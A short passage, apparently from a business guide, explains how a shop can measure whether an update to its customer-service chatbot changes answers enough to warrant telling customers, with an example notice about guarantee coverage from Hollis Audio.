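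To decide whether a change needs a notice, the shop can compare the old and new replies and count how often the difference would change what a customer does. Some replies will differ by chance, so the shop should also run the old version twice and make the same count. If 2% of replies differ in this way between the two old runs and 9% between the old and new versions, the shop should tell customers. A change to answers about safety, money or legal rights should get a notice even if it affects very few people.

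The notice should describe the effect, since most customers won't care about the wording. Hollis Audio could write, "Since June 3, our assistant tells you if the guarantee doesn't cover your problem. If you asked about the guarantee before then, please ask again." Some customers won't come back to read it, but the shop can use the version numbers to search the old chats for people who received a wrong answer and write to them before they post their earbuds.
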